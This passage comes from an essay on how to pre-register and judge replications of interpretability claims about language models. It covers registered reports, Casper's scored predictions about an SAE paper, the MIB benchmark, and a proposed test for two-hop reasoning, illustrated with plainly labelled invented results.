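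A single verdict can also combine studies that tested different things. Singh and colleagues cite Rivera and Africa (2026), who trained a Qwen model to notice steering and reported 95.5% detection with no false positives. This result shows that training can produce the ability, so it should not count as a replication of Lindsey's claim that the ability appears without such training.

However, separate verdicts give researchers more chances to report a success. If a paper contains twelve claims, a replication will probably confirm some of them, and those can go in its title. Listing the important claims before the test would limit this. People who have to act on a result also need an overall conclusion. A company considering whether to monitor a model through its reports of injected thoughts has to decide yes or no, even if only some of the claims replicate.

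The answer for that company depends on which parts its plan uses. If the monitor only needs to raise an alarm, detection is enough, and the evidence from Llama and Qwen is fairly encouraging at some layers. If it also needs to identify the thought, it depends on correct naming, which happened in at most about 14% of coherent answers in Lederman and Mahowald's tests. An overall verdict is therefore useful when it is for a particular use and combines only the parts needed for it.

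## Proposals for fixing the test in advance

Several testers in the six cases chose a measure or an explanation after seeing their results. Nanda looked at examples and counted the association test on Qwen as a success despite its poor scores, and Jacopin switched to a stricter count of rhymes. Both choices were reasonable, but readers can't tell whether either researcher would have made the same choice if the results had supported the opposite conclusion. Researchers in other fields deal with this by committing to a test before running it.

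### Pre-registration and registered reports

To pre-register a study, a researcher writes down the hypothesis, method and analysis before seeing the data, and deposits a dated copy that nobody can change unnoticed. The researcher can still run other analyses later, but readers can tell which ones were added. A registered report adds peer review at the planning stage. If a journal's reviewers accept the plan, the journal commits to publishing the results, whatever they are. The software engineering conference ICSME runs such a track, described in its *Call for Registrations*, to stop researchers from inventing hypotheses after they know the results and to advise them while they can still change the design.

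Both practices seem to reduce the number of positive results. Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015) found that 17 of 30 large American heart disease trials from before 2000 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of 25 later trials, which had to register that outcome in advance. In psychology, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens's *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021) found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but in only 44% of 71 registered reports.

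Neither comparison is an experiment. Heart treatment changed in other ways around 2000, and psychologists may save registered reports for hypotheses they doubt. But the differences are so large that selective reporting probably explains much of them. The figures don't show that the remaining positive results are more often true.

### Who has done this in interpretability

No interpretability venue appears to offer registered reports, but machine learning researchers have tried the format. A 2020 NeurIPS workshop reviewed experimental protocols before any results existed, according to *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026).

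Individual interpretability studies pre-registered tests in 2026. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) comes closest to a rule for replication across models, because it required two of its criteria to hold in at least three of the four models. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), on automatic scoring of neuron explanations, wrote out three possible outcomes for one test before running it. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* set thresholds for 15 hypotheses about small recurrent networks and rejected 13.

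A plan the replicator makes alone may not be enough if the original study leaves out details. When Jacopin tested the rhyme claim, he had to work out many of the settings himself because the original study gave no steering strengths or baseline probabilities and its figures were interactive rather than numeric.

*Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) has one of the most complete replication rules, though it studied behaviour rather than internals. It tested whether models from the same developer respond alike when a user pushes back. It predicted a profile of behaviours for each of four developers, and the claim would replicate if at least three profiles passed and at least four of six behaviours differed by developer. Any behaviour that appeared in under 5% of the relevant conversations counted as untestable. Without this last rule, someone could have counted the missing apologies from Google's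 models as a failure, when those models had too few chances to apologise while giving in.

Pre-registration is easier to cheat on with open-weight models than in drug trials. A trial has no results until people take the drug, but anyone can download Gemma, run a test in private and then register the version that worked. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of networks that model fluids, kept its test data sealed. For two of the three experiments, its code blocked access to that data unless the plan was on record and unchanged. Such safeguards also need checking, since the compression study reports that its own script for enforcing pre-registration was never connected to the project and probably never ran.

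*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous AI capabilities, asks developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion. To get full credit, they must also say whether they registered these criteria beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. A similar rule would suit replications of claims about Claude.

### Casper's predictions about Anthropic

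The nearest precedent for judging a claim about a closed model against prior expectations comes from the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper. On 5 May 2024, he published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would contain. That paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, came out later that month, and Casper scored it against his predictions in *EIS XIII* (2024).

| Predicted content | Probability | Casper's assessment |
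|---|---|---|
| People judging whether latents look coherent | 99% | Done |
| Steering with hand-picked latents | 95% | Done |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Done |
| Fixing a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data covered | 25% | Not done competitively |
| Fine-tuning through the SAE that beats standard methods | 20% | Not done |
| Showing that the model does badly on unfamiliar inputs when its SAE is active | 20% | Not done |
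| Detecting anomalies with the SAE | 15% | Not done |
| Adversarial training on the latents | 10% | Not done |
| Fixing a new bug that the SAE's training data did not cover | 5% | Not done |
| Arbitrary edits to the model's behaviour | 5% | Not done |

The paper earned 1 − p for each item it contained and −p for each one it lacked, where p is the probability:

(0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20) − (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) = −0.74

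Casper concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations. He praised its experiments but began to worry that "safety washing" might explain Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did.

Commenters disagreed about whether the criticism was fair. One thought it was too strong, because it matters whether SAEs work on large models and outsiders couldn't run that experiment. Another asked why steering didn't count as a practical task. Casper replied that Anthropic had chosen edits to suit its latents and hadn't compared them with other methods. He wanted an experiment that began with a predetermined list of edits. A third commenter defended him, saying that a paper can fall short of expectations and still be valuable.

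The score is weak evidence for either side. It equals the number of items in the paper, 3, minus the number he expected, 3.74, which gives −0.74. If the ten items were independent, his own probabilities implied about a 43% chance that the paper would include three or fewer. A forecaster who had given the last seven items no chance would have scored the same paper at +0.26. The case against the paper therefore has to rest on what it left out, which readers can assess without the score.

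Stephen Casper's forecasts were also about which experiments Anthropic would publish, not how they would turn out, and they depended on how the company divided its work into papers. A question on the prediction market Manifold, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, avoided the second problem by setting a deadline. It asked whether anyone would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten by 26 May 2025 on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. The market's creator invited objections and then resolved the question as "no".

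### A shared benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) proposes a benchmark that sets in advance much of what testers now choose themselves. It covers four tasks, including the indirect-object task and arithmetic, and supplies the altered prompts for each intervention. The altered prompts matter because they partly define the task. If an altered prompt replaces a name with a random one, a circuit that scores "Mary" above random names will pass, even if it doesn't distinguish "Mary" from "John".

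MIB also fixes how to score a circuit C against the full model N:

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m is the logit difference between two answers, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. If m is 4 for the full model, 0 for the ablated model and 3 for the circuit, then f is 0.75. MIB computes f at ten circuit sizes and combines the results, so nobody can report only the size with the best result.

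The type of ablation can matter as much as the size. According to *Case Studies*, a website that grades published interpretability claims, the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 recovers 87% of the model's performance when researchers replace the other components with their average activations. With other kinds of ablation, it recovers less than 50%.

Mueller and colleagues say that a model should generally be able to do a task well before anyone analyses how it does it, and they publish the models' accuracies. GPT-2 small scores 92% on the indirect-object task but 0% on addition. A tester has to measure ability because size is a poor guide to it. Llama 3.1 8B scores only 69% on the indirect-object task, while a Qwen model with a sixteenth as many parameters scores 99%.

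Part of the test data in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) is private, and for the indirect-object task it contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data. This makes it harder to tune a method to the test. But MIB ranks methods, and few of the disputed claims about Claude have a task in it. For planned rhymes, for instance, researchers would have to agree on what a correct result looks like and then add a task.

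### Saying what the evidence has to establish

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose that researchers disclose their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for an experiment to single out one causal explanation. Researchers making a causal claim would have to say so in the abstract, name their strategy for identifying the cause, and list their assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, they would have to test it, show how the conclusions change without it, or state what finding would count against it.

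One assumption behind the Dallas claim is that pushing a model from Texas towards California doesn't also push it directly towards Sacramento. If Lindsey and colleagues had listed this assumption, every replicator would have known to test it.

Lin and Liu support their proposal with two audits. In the first, one person coded ten well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of these assumptions. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions behind it. The second audit covered 30 papers and also found no such section, but its two coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they would almost certainly have missed one in the main text. When they judged how fully each paper disclosed its assumptions, they agreed on only 57% of papers. Lin and Liu say their position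 doesn't depend on these counts.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask researchers to commit to an estimand (the exact quantity that would answer the question), the class of interventions needed to measure it, and an equivalence class (the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well). For the Dallas claim, the estimand could be the share of questions on which replacing the state makes the model answer with the new state's capital. The equivalence class would include both "the model finds Texas, then looks up its capital" and "the model blends a general Texan quality with the idea of a capital", unless the test can distinguish them.

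In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence supports. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings. Nanda and others object that interpretability should be judged by whether it helps with well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task predicts success elsewhere only if the evidence rules out explanations that would work on that task and fail on the next. Their example is SAE-based classifiers that failed when the data changed.

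Both proposals would clarify what a replication has to test. Neither sets a pass mark, so a researcher could follow both and still decide afterwards whether a 30% success rate counts as confirmation.

### Code, money and credit

The original researchers could remove a lot of guesswork by running their method on an open-weight model and releasing the code and expected results. Outsiders could reproduce those results before trying another model, so a later failure would be less likely to come from a coding error. Anthropic did something similar for a study in which it trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams to find it, releasing an open-source replication of that model. Such releases give outsiders a working example but don't let them check the original claim about Claude.

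Shared software makes it easier to repeat a test on more models. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a tool by Zach Goldfine that lets a coding agent replicate an interpretability paper on a chosen model. Goldfine used it for a draft replication of the emotion study on six small models. But if everyone uses the same tool, one bug can produce several matching results that look independent.

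The Echo Prize pays students and other newcomers to replicate AI safety results. They must submit a plan for approval and pre-registration before they start, and the organisers pay for a report whether or not the result replicates. The bounty shrinks after the first attempt because the organisers consider that attempt much more informative than the second. This makes sense when a study reruns the same test, but less sense when it tests the claim on a different model. If the first tester chose the wrong layer in the new model, a second who tries the right one may learn more.

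Researchers have had little career incentive to do this work, but that is starting to change. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge began in 2018 and becomes an official track at a major conference for the first time this month, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026). NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* welcomes confirmations, partial replications and failures, but asks for replications of papers from top machine learning conferences and journals. Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research on its own website, so replications of some of the best-known claims about Claude may not qualify.

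Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, propose a public platform for results too small for a paper, such as failed replications and criticisms. As an example, they cite Chughtai and colleagues' account of how small networks compose the elements of a group, which conflicts with Stander and colleagues' (2024) conclusion about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right but that their results couldn't be compared directly because their methods differed. *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"*, a 2026 proposal for software engineering, would let several teams carry out one registered plan, which would have prevented that sort of mismatch.

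### Objections

Requiring pre-registration is harder to justify for original studies than for replications, because researchers who must specify everything in advance may miss what they weren't looking for, and in a replication somebody has already done the exploring. Lan and colleagues accept that a young field like interpretability benefits from starting out free-form, but they think it now has enough experience to begin setting standards. Pre-registration also leaves researchers free to explore, provided they label the results. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) registered its main set of interventions, dated its amendments and marked later analyses as post hoc. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) credits fixed thresholds with three of its most useful findings, because a clear failure showed that something needed explaining.

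People will also optimise for any fixed target. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that studying the same few tasks can lead researchers to improve on those tasks alone, so they included two tasks that interpretability researchers had rarely or never studied. Keeping test questions private also helps, but somebody has to keep replacing them.

The work involved is a stronger objection for small teams. The test often needs little computing, but writing good questions and running proper controls takes more effort. Sharing the questions would spread that effort across teams and make the results easier to compare.

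### A specification for two-hop questions

The specification below is an example that nobody has used, and its thresholds are judgement calls. It tests the claim that language models answer two-hop questions through an intermediate concept, as Haiku and Gemma 2 2B do with Texas.

1. The claim covers every transformer language model that can answer the questions in English without writing out its steps. It predicts that the model works out the intermediate and uses it, and it allows for a direct route as well. Each verdict applies to one model.
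2. Someone outside the team writes 540 questions in three equal families: from a city to its US state to the state's capital, from a landmark to its country to the currency, and from a novel to its author to the author's country of birth. The tester gets 180 for tuning. The other 360 stay sealed until the tester has registered every setting, and they involve different states, countries and authors. Each question comes with a replacement intermediate that leads to a different answer, such as California for Texas.
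3. A question is usable if the model gets it right without any intervention, gets each hop right separately, and knows the answer for the replacement. A model is eligible if it has at least 180 usable sealed questions, with 50 or more in each family.
4. The tester computes concept vectors for all the intermediates and answers at nine relative depths, from 10% to 90% of the way through the layers. The sentences for Texas mention neither Dallas nor Austin, and the same rule applies to the other vectors.

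The intervention exchanges two concepts. From the last token of the clue ("Dallas") to the end of the question, the tester replaces each activation x at one depth with

x + k(a − b)(v_new − v_old)

where v_old and v_new are the vectors for Texas and California. The numbers a and b are the amounts of v_old and v_new in x, fitted by least squares after subtracting the model's average activation. With k = 1, this is an exact exchange. The tester also tries k = 2 and k = 4, and stops intervening when the model starts to answer.

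| Measure | Intervention and question | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| S, the main test | Exchange Texas and California in "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" | The answer becomes "Sacramento" |
| A, the rival explanation | Exchange Austin and Sacramento in the same question, at the same depth and k | The answer becomes "Sacramento" |
| First positive control | Exchange Texas and California in "The state containing Dallas is" | The answer becomes "California" |
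| Second positive control | Exchange Texas and California in "The capital of Texas is" | The answer becomes "Sacramento" |
| First negative control | Push equally hard in a random direction in the Dallas question | The answer becomes "Sacramento" |
| Second negative control | Exchange Texas and California in the same question about Chicago | The answer becomes "Sacramento" |

Each measure is the percentage of usable questions with the listed outcome. Measure A tests for the direct push towards the new answer that Nanda's team couldn't rule out on Qwen. Such a push would make A at least as high as S.

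The positive controls test the two hops separately. If both succeed, the method can change a state that the model has inferred, and the model can look up a capital from the changed state. It is then much harder to blame the method for a failure on the combined question.

The tester tries all 27 combinations of depth and k on the tuning questions, then fixes the one with the largest S − A. Each positive control uses the combination at which it succeeds most often. The tester opens the sealed questions only after fixing these combinations, and calculates 95% intervals by resampling the intermediates instead of the questions, because questions that share an intermediate, such as Texas, aren't independent evidence.

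The tester goes down this table and stops at the first rule that fits.

| Verdict | Rule |
|---|---|
| Inconclusive | The model isn't eligible, a positive control is below 70%, or a negative control is above 10% |
| Contradiction | The upper end of the interval for S is below 10% at all 27 combinations |
| Confirmation | In every family, the lower end for S is above 40% and the lower end for S − A is above 0 |
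| Qualification | Over all the questions together, the lower end for S is above 10% and the lower end for S − A is above 0 |
| Inconclusive | Anything else |

The 40% threshold is set below the 54% and 70% that Gurnee and colleagues got from similar swaps on two Claude models, to allow for cruder vectors. A contradiction requires failure at every combination, so that a poor choice of layer can't produce one.

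Before the first run, the tester registers the code and the names of all the models. A journal or another third party agrees to publish the results for every registered model, including any that turn out to be ineligible. The test requires at most about 33,000 short answers per model. Its rules don't refer to any particular latent or attention head, so Anthropic could run it on Claude without changing them.

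Here are invented results for two imaginary models, Alder with 40 layers and Birch with 64. Intervals are in brackets.

| Result | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Usable sealed questions | 251 | 204 |
| Chosen depth | 40% (layer 16) | 50% (layer 32) |
| Positive controls | 91% and 88% | 84% and 79% |
| Negative controls | 0% and 3% | 1% and 6% |
| S, all questions | 58% (49 to 67) | 61% (51 to 71) |
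| S, cities | 72% (58 to 84) | 66% (50 to 80) |
| S, landmarks | 66% (52 to 79) | 63% (47 to 78) |
| S, novels | 34% (21 to 48) | 54% (38 to 70) |
| A, all questions | 22% | 64% |
| S − A, all questions | 36 points (26 to 46) | −3 points (−13 to 7) |
| Verdict | Qualification | Inconclusive |

A tester who looked only at S would have reported two confirmations. Alder misses one because the lower end for novels is 21%, below 40%. The claim holds for Alder overall, but the evidence is weaker when the intermediate is an author.

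In Birch, exchanging the answers works about as well as exchanging the intermediates, so the main result could come from pushing the model directly towards the new answer. The next registered test on Birch should use questions whose answers are less related to the intermediates, such as an animal's number of legs. If Birch's S had stayed near 2% at all 27 combinations, with the same controls, the verdict would have been a contradiction. The claim about every eligible model would then be false, regardless of the result on Alder.
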